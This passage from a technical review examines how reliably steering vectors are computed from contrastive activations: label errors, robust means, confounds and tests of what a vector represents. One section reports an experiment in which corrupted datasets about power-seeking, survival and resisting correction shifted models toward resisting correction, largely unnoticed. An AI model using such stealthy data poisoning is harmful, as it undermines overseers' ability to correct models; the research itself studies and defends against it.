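Low agreement also makes the vector short, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. The average paired difference was about twice as long as the vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable ones. If all the differences for a behaviour had the same length, these ratios would correspond to agreements of about 0.5 and less than 0.25, respectively.

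The same ratios give an estimate of how quickly the direction should stabilise as pairs are added. For paired texts, T is roughly the squared ratio minus 1, so a ratio of 2 gives T = 3 and a ratio of 4 gives T = 15. A cosine of 0.95 between two independent vectors would require about 57 pairs at a ratio of 2 and 285 at a ratio of 4. Braun did find that vectors for the more steerable behaviours converged faster.

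For most behaviours, vectors from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with a reference vector from 500 pairs. This overstates their reproducibility, because the 500 pairs included the 150. By the calculation above, a cosine of 0.95 with this reference corresponds to about 0.86 between vectors from two separate sets of 150 pairs. Very small samples produce much less reproducible vectors. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that vectors from 5 to 30 examples varied so widely that the variation hid any real differences between types of prompt.

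Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested agreement on six models and 38 datasets, together with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |μ+ − μ−|² / (tr Σ+ + tr Σ−)

The denominator is the total variance of the two sets, so the SNR is 1/T for unpaired texts. They measured steerability by how fast the model's preference for the intended answer rose with steering strength. Across the six models, steerability had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.82 with agreement and 0.69 to 0.82 with the SNR. With all models pooled, the correlations were still 0.65 and 0.74 after they controlled for differences between datasets.

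In artificial data with a known concept direction, the SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference in means matched that direction. This supports the idea that well-separated sets are easier to steer because their vector is more accurate. But the artificial data were built with a single concept direction, so they cannot show that real behaviours have one.

All of these results are correlations, and part of Braun's may be an artefact of vector length. Braun added the vectors without rescaling them, so behaviours with low agreement got shorter vectors and were steered more weakly. The number of questions on which steering backfired is better evidence, because it depends on the direction of the change rather than its size.

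Braun's comparison of prompts is a stronger reason for caution. When prompts told the model to show or avoid the behaviour and left the answer open, ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 with the reference vector for most behaviours, yet the resulting vectors steered no better overall. The instruction adds a similar component to every paired difference, which raises agreement whether or not that component represents the behaviour. The test questions had the same format as the prompts that included an answer, which may have favoured vectors from those prompts. Even so, agreement is a safer guide when comparing behaviours under one template than when comparing templates.

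*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) concludes instead that the distance between the average positive and negative activations is a poor predictor of steering success. In its experiments, more contrastive examples improved steering while that distance shrank. The paper recommends collecting more examples rather than looking for maximally different ones.

The advice to collect more examples is sound, but sampling error alone would make the distance shrink as the sample grows. The expected squared length of a difference in means is |d|²(1 + T/N), where d is the true difference and N is the number of texts per set. With T = 10, the vector is about 1.5 times as long as d when each set has eight texts, and only 1.04 times as long when each has 128. The raw distance is therefore a poor way to compare samples of different sizes.

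Small samples also inflate the agreement between the differences and their mean. Eight differences in random directions have an average cosine of about 0.35 with their mean, compared with 0.06 for 250. Measuring agreement on pairs that were not used to compute the vector avoids this problem.

A few unusually large differences can also dominate the average. If nine paired differences are (1, 0) and the tenth is (0, 10), their mean is (0.9, 1), which points 48 degrees away from the first nine. Scaling every difference to length 1 before averaging gives (0.9, 0.1), which is only 6 degrees away. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) tried this on Gemma 3 27B. Steering improved for 12 of 20 concepts and never worsened by more than one point. The largest gain was for a concept in which a few differences were roughly ten times as long as the rest. The paper recommends the ordinary average for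 two other models, whose differences varied less in length. Braun found no such problem in Llama-2-7B-chat, where the lengths had a roughly bell-shaped distribution for every behaviour.

### How wrong labels change the average

Some label errors only shorten the vector, while others turn it. Suppose that somebody swaps the positive and negative labels in a randomly chosen fraction e of the pairs. The swapped pairs contribute −d on average instead of d, so the expected vector is

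(1 − e)d + e(−d) = (1 − 2e)d

Swapping the labels in 20% of the pairs shortens the vector by 40% but doesn't change its direction. At 50% the vector is zero, and above 50% it points in the opposite direction.

Swaps also make the direction harder to estimate, because they shrink the signal without reducing the variation between pairs. If T is 3 for correctly labelled pairs, swapping the labels in 20% of them raises T to about 10, so the researcher needs more than three times as many pairs for the same precision.

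Wrong labels leave the direction unchanged only if the errors are unrelated to the content. Suppose four fifths of the pairs differ by (2, 0) and one fifth by (2, 2), so the correct vector is (2, 0.4). Swapping the labels in a random 20% of the pairs gives (1.2, 0.24) on average, which points the same way. If the swapped pairs are exactly those that differ by (2, 2), the result is (1.2, −0.4), about 30 degrees from the correct direction. A judge model that consistently mislabels one kind of answer could cause this error.

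Neutral texts in the positive set can turn the vector as well. If they make up a fraction q of it, the difference becomes

(1 − q)(μ+ − μ−) + q(μ0 − μ−)

In the earlier example, joy was (3, 2), grief (−2, 2) and neutral text (0, 0), leaving out the part that all texts share. If 20% of the texts labelled joyful are actually neutral, joy minus grief changes from (5, 0) to (4.4, −0.4), which turns the vector by 5 degrees. If 50% are neutral, it becomes (3.5, −1), which is 16 degrees from the original. If both sets contain the same proportion of neutral texts, the vector gets shorter but keeps its direction.

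### Experiments with corrupted data

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, deliberately corrupted datasets for six behaviours: coordinating with other AIs, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, trying to survive, and resisting correction. Each behaviour had 1,000 contrastive pairs, 800 for computing the steering vector and 200 for testing it. They steered Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, and measured how much steering raised the score of the answer that showed the behaviour relative to the other answer.

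In experiments, steering mostly withstood corruption of up to 10 to 20% of the data, whether the corruption replaced pairs with strings of random characters, swapped their labels, or inserted pairs about a different behaviour.

Random text affects both sets alike, so its contribution cancels and the expected vector is (1 − e)d. The next table compares this with swapping and shows the vector's expected length as a share of its length with clean data.

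| Share of corrupted pairs | Random text | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The results fit this arithmetic well. Steering changed little even when 40% of the examples were random text, which should shorten the vector as much as swapping 20% of the labels. Swapping more than 20% of the labels weakened steering considerably for most behaviours. Both kinds of corruption shortened the vector but hardly changed its direction.

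Anderson and colleagues chose the steering strength with the clean vector and kept it fixed. They note that adjusting the strength afterwards could almost completely undo the damage from swapped labels. The vector's length doesn't affect how a detector ranks texts by score.

Pairs about another behaviour turn the vector, because their differences share a direction of their own. If that direction is g, the expected vector is

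(1 − e)d + e·g

The vectors for coordinating with other AIs and for resisting correction had a cosine of −0.67 in Llama. If the two vectors were equally long, replacing 30% of the coordination pairs with pairs about resisting correction would turn the coordination vector by 24 degrees and cut its length to 55% of the original. In the experiment, this mixture weakened steering towards coordination and shifted the model towards resisting correction.

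Inserting pairs from another behaviour does less damage when the two behaviours have similar vectors. The vectors for coordination and seeking power had a cosine similarity of 0.80, so the same replacement should turn the vector by 11 degrees and leave its length almost unchanged. The measured effects were smaller and less consistent. The inserted pairs sometimes improved steering towards the intended behaviour, although they still pushed the model towards the other behaviour as well.

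This kind of corruption could easily go unnoticed. A small amount barely changes steering towards the intended behaviour, and scores on a general 100-question test barely changed either. A researcher would have to test for the inserted behaviour to find it. The effect varied by model. In Mistral and OLMo, inserting pairs about resisting correction weakened steering towards coordination but did not make the models resist correction more.

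When Anderson and colleagues repeated part of the study with 8,068 training pairs, the results varied much less from run to run, but corruption did about as much harm as before. More data averages out random variation, but it cannot remove an error that affects the same share of a larger dataset, or the systematic differences discussed in the next section.

### Robust means

A robust mean estimates the average while limiting the influence of outliers. Anderson and colleagues had the best results with a method by Lee and Valiant. The method starts from the ordinary mean, identifies a central region of the data, gives points outside it less weight the farther away they are, and averages again. Anderson and colleagues applied it to the positive and negative activations separately and subtracted one result from the other.

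In a simplified example, the numbers are 0, 1, 1, 2 and 16. Their mean is 4, although four of them are close to 1. Those four lie within 4 of the mean and keep a weight of 1, while 16 lies 12 away and gets a weight of 4/12. This reduces the outlier's influence and lowers the average to about 2.2.

When the corruption was random text, Lee and Valiant's method matched the result from clean data up to 30% corruption. With swapped labels, it came close to the clean result except at 40%. It did this mainly by restoring the vector's length, since the vector pointed in about the same direction as the ordinary mean. The method also worked well against inserted pairs from behaviours with opposing vectors, and had almost no effect on clean datasets.

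The method was unreliable when the two behaviours had similar vectors. In one test, pairs about seeking power contaminated a dataset about seeking wealth, and the method produced a vector closer to the one for power than the ordinary mean did. Anderson and colleagues explain that it had treated correct activations as outliers. The positions of the activations don't identify which group represents the intended concept, so a method that uses only those positions can favour the wrong group.

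Other robust estimators mostly did no better than the ordinary mean, and some found no outliers at all. Anderson and colleagues suspect this is because the activations are not normally distributed and have more dimensions than there are data points.

Ordinary variation also makes mislabelled texts hard to detect by distance. If T is 10 and both sets vary equally, a correctly labelled text typically lies 2.24|d| from the average of its set, and a mislabelled text lies about 2.45|d| away, less than 10% farther. A rule that discards only clear outliers would keep nearly all of the mislabelled texts. Lee and Valiant's method reduces weights gradually and can make some use of small differences in distance, which may be another reason it did better.

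Anderson and colleagues tried applying the robust estimators to paired differences instead of to each set. This usually removed less of the corruption, although one might expect swapped labels to be easier to spot in the differences, where the contributions of the shared question cancel. Checking labels by hand is slower but does not depend on the geometry of the activations. If a researcher reads 100 randomly chosen pairs and finds no errors, the error rate in the whole set is probably below 3%, far less than the amount that weakened steering in these experiments.

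## Confounds and tests of what the operator represents

A researcher can label every text correctly and still compute a vector for the wrong property. If 90% of the honest texts are about medicine but only 20% of the dishonest ones are, the difference in means includes 70% of whatever that topic adds to an activation. Adding more texts with the same imbalance doesn't remove this confound, and rereading the labels doesn't reveal it. To detect it, a researcher has to test the vector on texts or tasks where either the concept or the other property is present without the other.

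### A topic planted on purpose

Xenos and colleagues measured the damage from such a confound by creating one. They took ten AxBench concepts, sorted the instructions into five topic groups by their activations, and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, while the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single group. The table gives the steering scores, from 0 to 2, for vectors computed from each dataset.

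| Vector | Natural mix | One topic dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean centred on all classes | 0.565 | 0.306 |
| The same, with the topic direction removed | – | 0.583 |
| Contrastive covariance steering | about 0.62 | 0.543 |

With the skewed data, the centred mean had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. That leaves at most 53% of the vector's length for everything else, including the concept. Removing the topic direction brought the score back to its old level, so the skewed data still contained the concept, but the topic component had obscured it.

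Removing the direction this way requires topic labels, and a researcher who had them could have balanced the topics instead. The method in the last row of the table doesn't need topic labels.

### Contrastive covariance steering

The method filters the centred mean by comparing how the target class and the other classes vary. For each class c, it computes a scatter matrix around the mean of all class means, μ_G:

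S_c = (1/n_c) Σ (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ

This matrix is large along a direction if the class varies along it or if the class average lies far out along it. The method then subtracts the average scatter of the other classes from that of the target class t:

A_t = S_t − r · (average of S_c over the other classes)

The number r sets how heavily scatter in the other classes counts against a direction. The k eigenvectors of A_t with the largest eigenvalues are the directions along which the target stands out most. The concept vector is the projection of μ_t − μ_G onto the span of these eigenvectors.

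A two-entry example shows the effect. Let the first entry represent the concept and the second the topic, and let the target's centred mean be (1, 2), which points 63 degrees away from the concept axis. Within the target class, the entries vary independently with variances of 1 and 0.5, because nearly all its texts share a topic. The other classes cover many topics, so their average scatter is 0.5 along the first axis and 9 along the second. With r = 1,

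S_t = [[2, 2], [2, 4.5]] and A_t = [[1.5, 2], [2, −4.5]]

The leading eigenvector of A_t is about (0.96, 0.29), so keeping only that direction gives a vector 17 degrees from the concept axis. Setting r to 3 reduces the angle to 5 degrees. With r = 0, the other classes have no effect, and the angle is 61 degrees.

The filter requires a concept label for each text, but not a label for its topic. It works only if the classes other than the target vary in the confound. If every text about the target concept mentions lighthouses and no other text does, the other classes hardly vary in the confound, and the vector keeps its lighthouse component. Like the removal of neutral directions, the filter can also remove too much. For example, it can remove pleasantness from a vector for joy if the other classes are emotions that differ widely in pleasantness.

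In the planted-topic test, the filtered vector had a cosine of only 0.071 with the topic direction. Its score fell by 12% when one topic dominated, compared with 46% for the centred mean. These percentages are a fairer comparison than the scores of 0.543 and 0.306 because the filtered vector also scored higher with the natural mix.

On the full benchmarks, which cover topics, personality traits, emotions and truthfulness, the filtered vector beat every other steering vector in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Xenos and colleagues tuned k and r separately for each concept, which helped, but the vector still won in 10 of the 12 with one fixed setting. They also had 23 people rate 296 of the answers without knowing which method produced them. These raters ranked the five methods they saw in the same order as the judge model did.

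A quick way to spot a confound is to apply the model's final step, which converts activations into token scores, directly to the vector and see which tokens score highest. For a concept about dates in computer programs, the top tokens for the plain difference in means included "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", while those for the filtered vector were fragments of date-handling code. This method gives only a hint, because it skips the layers between the vector and the output.

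### When the label coincides with the answer

When labels depend on whether the model succeeds, they can coincide with which answer it gives. This is almost unavoidable for the model that Yuan and Vlachos (2026) study in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*. They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether the first statement in a pair entails or contradicts the second. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". The model answered "entailment" nearly every time and correctly classified none of the 4,957 contradictions.

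To repair this, they subtracted the average activation for failures from the average for successes at layer 13 of 16. According to their appendix, both sets consisted of 100 contradiction problems, and the successes came from prompts with worked examples, though the main text describes the sets differently. On these problems, the model succeeded by writing "contradiction" and failed by writing "entailment". The difference in means therefore mixes correct reasoning with the answer itself, and the data cannot separate the two. The same problem arises when the honest option is always labelled A.

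Balancing the answers would require four groups of problems: right and wrong answers of "entailment", and right and wrong answers of "contradiction". The two "contradiction" groups are nearly empty, because without help the model got no contradictions right and wrongly answered "contradiction" on only two of 500 sampled entailment problems.

When Yuan and Vlachos added the vector only to contradiction problems, accuracy on them rose from 0 to 100%, and nothing else changed. This does not show that the repair worked, because a program that always printed "contradiction" would achieve the same result if it were applied only to those problems.

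### The cross-rule test

Their test, cross-rule transfer, applies the vector to problems that the model already solves and that use the same answer words. It has four steps:

1. Find rules on which the unsteered model is at least 95% accurate.
2. Add the vector to every problem under those rules.
3. Measure how far accuracy falls, and count how many of the new errors consist of the answer that the vector was supposed to encourage.
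4. If accuracy stays at 95% or above, classify the change as a repair of the reasoning. If it falls and that one answer dominates the errors, classify it as a bias towards the answer.

On 500 entailment problems, the vector cut accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%. In all 298 errors, the model wrongly answered "contradiction". Using a principal component instead of the difference in means cut accuracy to 44.2%. Vectors computed from failures on MNLI, a dataset of more natural sentences, cut accuracy there from at least 95% to 35.4%.

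Ordinary checks for side effects, such as a trivia test, can miss this fault. Trivia answers don't contain the word "contradiction", so pushing the model towards that word leaves the score unchanged.

The cross-rule test does not identify the fault by itself, though. Steering with a valid concept vector is supposed to push all inputs towards the concept, so even a vector that truly represented "these statements conflict" should make compatible statements look conflicting when added to every problem. A pass can also mislead, because a vector too weak to have any effect leaves existing skills intact.

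Other results greatly strengthen the case for a bias towards the answer word. The model writes out its reasoning before its answer. Adding the vector only at the answer token produced the full repair, while adding it only during the reasoning produced none. Yuan and Vlachos also tried leaving the activations unchanged and adding a constant to the output scores of the answer words, matched in size to the vector's effect. The two interventions gave identical accuracy on three further reasoning benchmarks.

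The paper is inconsistent about weaker steering. According to the text, no strength restores accuracy on contradiction problems without ruining it on entailment problems. But the strength sweep lists perfect accuracy on the whole benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1, and a collapse only at 1.5, the strength used in the cross-rule test. Even if the sweep is right, the vector could still be a bias towards one answer. Suppose the unsteered model scores "entailment" above "contradiction" by 4 on entailment problems and by 1 on contradiction problems, so it always answers "entailment". Shifting the balance towards "contradiction" by 2.5 makes every answer correct, and shifting it by 5 makes every answer "contradiction".

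In that case the model would already have distinguished the two kinds of problem, and only its threshold would have been wrong. The cross-rule test would show whether this happened only if it were run at several strengths.

### Answer letters and answer words

Balancing the answer letters in two-option questions removes the letter's average effect from the vector, but the letter may still have an effect when the vector is used. Tan, Chanin and colleagues found this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), where they tested 40 datasets on Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-chat. They randomised which letter stood for the intended answer, and also which word did when the options were "Yes" and "No".

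They then added each vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and recorded how far the score of the intended answer exceeded that of the other. Steerability is the slope of a line fitted to these values. In several datasets, nearly half the questions had a negative slope, which means steering made the intended answer less likely.

The answer's letter (A or B) and its wording ("Yes" or "No") often predicted how a question responded to steering. Most datasets were easier to steer towards "Yes" than towards "No". The letter that was easier to steer towards varied by dataset. It was B for a dataset about accepting correction and A for one about the model's awareness of itself.

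Suppose adding a vector raises the score of the intended answer by 1 because of the concept, and raises the score of the letter A by 2, whatever A stands for. The slope is then 3 when the intended answer is A and −1 when it is B. The average of 1 looks like moderate success, although the vector shifts the model away from the intended answer on half of the questions. Balancing the data guards against such a letter effect only if the letter and concept effects add up in the activations and later layers treat both letters alike. Reporting the slope separately for each letter exposes the problem.

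The letter explains much of the variation in some datasets and little in others. Braun, whose later study also used two-option questions, offers another explanation. When the paired differences point in many directions, the behaviour may not correspond to any single direction, and a constant shift then poorly approximates the change the model would need.

The two explanations overlap. In a balanced set, half of the paired differences are 2c + 2l and half are 2c − 2l, where c is the concept's contribution and l is the letter's. If l is twice as long as c and perpendicular to it, the differences have a cosine of only 0.45 with their average, even though the concept's direction is the same in every pair. Low agreement in such data could come partly from the letters. Measuring agreement separately for each letter would show how much the letters contribute.

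### Negated statements

Marks and Tegmark (*The Geometry of Truth*, 2023) and Bürger and colleagues (*Truth Is Universal*, 2024) found that truth directions learned from affirmative statements can fail on negated ones. One possible reason is that a set of affirmative statements confounds truth with association, meaning whether the things a sentence names belong together.

| Statement | Truth | Association |
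|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | + | + |
| Paris is in Japan. | − | − |
| Paris is not in France. | − | + |
| Paris is not in Japan. | + | − |

Let t be the vector that truth adds or subtracts and a the vector that association adds or subtracts. The first two rows give a difference in means of 2t + 2a, which perfectly separates true from false affirmative statements, including held-out ones. On negated statements, the outcome depends on whether t or a is larger, as it did for the probes tested on inverted expectations. If a is larger, the difference in means systematically ranks false negated statements above true ones.

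If negated statements make up a fraction q of both the true and the false set, the difference in means becomes 2t + 2(1 − 2q)a. Half of the association term remains at q = 25%, and it disappears at 50%. The word "not" may also add its own component to every negated statement, but this cancels if both sets contain the word equally often.

A vector trained on negated statements may still fail on other constructions. For example, "It is a myth that Paris is in Japan" reverses the link between truth and association without using "not". Any construction missing from the stimulus set is a candidate for a further test.

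### Tests on other texts and on the model's behaviour

Testing on held-out texts from the same set does not reveal any of these faults, because those texts contain the same coincidence. More demanding tests rule out more alternative explanations.

| Test | What a pass supports | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out texts from the same set | The vector does not depend on accidents of the training texts | Both sets of texts share a confound |
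| Other datasets, languages or prompts | The vector does not depend on one source | All the sources share a confound |
| Natural text | The vector finds the concept where nobody planted it | It finds other things as well |
| Shuffled labels, random vectors | The result depends on the labels and the direction | A confound coincides with the labels |
| Steering | Adding the vector changes the output as intended | It acts only on the answer word, or another vector would do as well |
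| Removal | The model uses something along this direction | The direction mixes the concept with something else |

For the story vectors, the easier tests quickly stop being informative. When Scherbakov and colleagues calculated the vectors without one language and then classified the stories in that language, the median AUROC was between 0.997 and 0.999. When they left out a genre instead, it was at least 0.999. These figures rule out a vector that works only for German or only for fables. But any patterns that the generating models produce in every language and genre would also raise the scores.

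They therefore searched natural text. For each of the 1,036 concept pairs, they scored samples of 128,000 texts from chatbot conversations and from web pages, and kept the 128 highest-scoring texts for each pole. A judge model then checked the passages the vector had marked and accepted a text if at least one of them clearly expressed the pole.

| Accepted texts | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
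| At least 1 | 1,036 | 1,036 | 1,036 |
| At least 16 | 1,025 | 1,026 | 1,030 |
| At least 64 | 920 | 934 | 953 |

The entries are numbers of concept pairs, counted in whichever collection yielded more examples. Contrasts of style, such as formal versus casual, gave the most examples, and specialised contrasts, such as safe memory access versus memory errors in code, gave the fewest.

Finding one example is weak evidence, because if 1% of all texts express a concept, 128 texts chosen at random will include at least one about 72% of the time. Sixteen or more would be extremely unlikely at that rate, so the second row is strong evidence for rare concepts. It is weaker evidence for formality, which many texts show. Judging a random sample of texts alongside the top-ranked ones would estimate the base rate for each concept.

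The search also covers only the top of the ranking, so it cannot measure how often the vector misses texts that express the concept. Anyone using the vector to monitor for dangerous behaviour would need to know this.

Their steering test covered 1,035 of the pairs, each with 24 prompts that raised the theme without favouring a pole. The answers were rated much as on AxBench, and those at the best layer and strength scored 1.24 out of 2 for Qwen, 1.27 for Llama and 1.18 for Gemma. Passing both tests is much better evidence than passing only one, because a vector might find honest conversations through a confound that doesn't make the model write honestly, or might push the model towards certain words without being able to find honesty in other people's texts.

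Another test of a steering vector is whether it still works when the prompt changes. Tan and colleagues computed vectors under one prompt and used them under others that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. They measured transfer by dividing the steerability of the original vector under the new prompt by that of a vector computed under the new prompt. Datasets that steered well under the original prompt generally did so under the new ones too, though steering was weaker on average, particularly in Qwen. Transfer worked best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, which is a practical limitation because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't already do.

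### Shuffled labels and random vectors

A good test result means little if a meaningless vector would achieve it too. Researchers can check whether the labels matter by shuffling them, computing a new vector by the same formula and repeating the test. They can check whether any disturbance of that size would produce the same result by repeating the test with a random vector of the same length.

Yuan and Vlachos found that random vectors and vectors perpendicular to the original did not change the answers. But a vector derived from shuffled labels changed every answer on the contradiction problems to "contradiction" and scored 100%.

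They explain this by the coincidence between label and answer, but shuffling the labels should break that coincidence. If two groups of 100 activations lie at opposite points, +l and −l, randomly regrouping them gives a difference between group means that averages zero and is typically about 7% as long as the original. The likely explanation is that they scale every vector to length 1 before adding it. If the activations vary mainly along the line between the two answers, even a small leftover difference lies along that line, and scaling restores it to full length.

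The sign of the leftover is random, so about half of all shuffles should push towards "entailment" instead. A single shuffle is therefore a poor control. Many shuffles give a range of results to compare with the real vector's result, and keeping each vector at its natural length prevents a tiny difference from having the effect of a large one.

Random vectors are an easy control to beat because they are nearly perpendicular to every direction the model uses. A vector for an unrelated concept, computed from texts in the same format, is a harder control because it contains the template, style and answer words that the vector being tested might also contain.

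### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that no steering test can show which direction represents a concept, because many vectors have the same effect. Their argument starts from a linear approximation. If one adds a vector v with strength α at some layer, the scores of all possible next tokens change from o₀ to roughly

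o ≈ o₀ + αJv

The Jacobian matrix J measures how sensitive each token's score is to each entry of the activation. If some direction v₀ has no effect on the scores, so that Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv. The vectors v and v + v₀ therefore produce the same output even though they point in different directions. The same is true if v₀ is replaced by any multiple of it, so infinitely many vectors produce the same output as v.

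The argument assumes that the layers are smooth enough for the approximation, that the prompts are varied enough for different levels of a trait to produce different activations, and that steering has some effect. It also assumes that J maps at least one direction to zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath support this last assumption by noting that language models respond strongly to far fewer directions than they have dimensions.

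A single vector v₀ may not work for every prompt, because J changes from prompt to prompt and their definition of equivalence requires equal outputs on all prompts. For example, if an activation has two entries, and one prompt's output depends only on the first while another's depends only on the second, no direction leaves both outputs unchanged. A direction with a weak effect is not enough for exact equivalence either. Their proof therefore establishes exact equivalence for a single prompt under the approximation, and across all prompts only if they share a direction that has no effect on the output.

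They tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, including formality and truthfulness. They added random perpendicular vectors to each steering vector and had classifiers score the answers for the trait. The average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their 0.2 cutoff for a negligible difference.

The trait scores hardly changed, but the outputs did. A separate test used vectors perpendicular to v and of the same length, and measured the distance between the sets of token scores. In the formality test on Llama, adding v moved the scores by 119, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by a further 64. Across models and traits, the perpendicular vector had between 54% and 105% of the effect of v.

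Venkatesh and Kurapath stress instead that adding the perpendicular vector changed the scores 27 to 53% less than replacing v with a random vector did. But replacing v is a bigger change, because it removes v as well as adding another vector. If the removal and the addition have unrelated effects, the distances should combine like the legs of a right triangle, which for formality in Llama gives √(119² + 64²) ≈ 135. The measured distance was 137, so this geometry accounts for the gap.

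In another of their comparisons, for sentiment in Llama, the difference in means and a principal component had a cosine of −0.54, yet the classifier scores after steering differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. An ignored direction cannot explain this, because if the part of the principal component orthogonal to the difference in means had no effect, the component would steer the opposite way at about half strength. Perhaps neither vector moved the sentiment score very far.

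In a test with prompts from several settings, the difference between steering with and without the perpendicular vector reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness. The researchers attribute this to noisier classifier scores. But noise would increase the standard deviation, which would make the measured difference smaller.

The experiments do support the weaker claim that many different vectors can produce the same score on one trait. Researchers who check only whether answers became more formal will not notice if a perpendicular component of the vector has changed something else. They should compare the full output, or at least several traits.

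Evidence from the activations narrows the choice of vector further. Venkatesh and Kurapath allow the researcher to observe activations, but they define equivalence by outputs alone. Suppose the output depends only on the first entry of the activation. Adding (1, 0) or (1, 1) to the activation then has the same effect on the output. But a text with the activation (0, 3) has a dot product of 0 with the first vector and 3 with the second, so the two vectors would detect different texts.

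Removal also separates them. It deletes the part of an activation that lies along the vector, using the same projection that removes neutral directions from a concept vector. Removing the direction of (1, 0) from the activation (2, 0) leaves (0, 0), so the concept no longer affects the output. Removing the direction of (1, 1) leaves (1, −1), and half of the effect remains. Removal is better evidence than adding a vector that the model uses the direction, because it acts on what the model computed by itself. Partial success is hard to interpret, because the vector may contain an irrelevant component, as (1, 1) does here, or the model may also represent the concept somewhere else that the removal did not affect.
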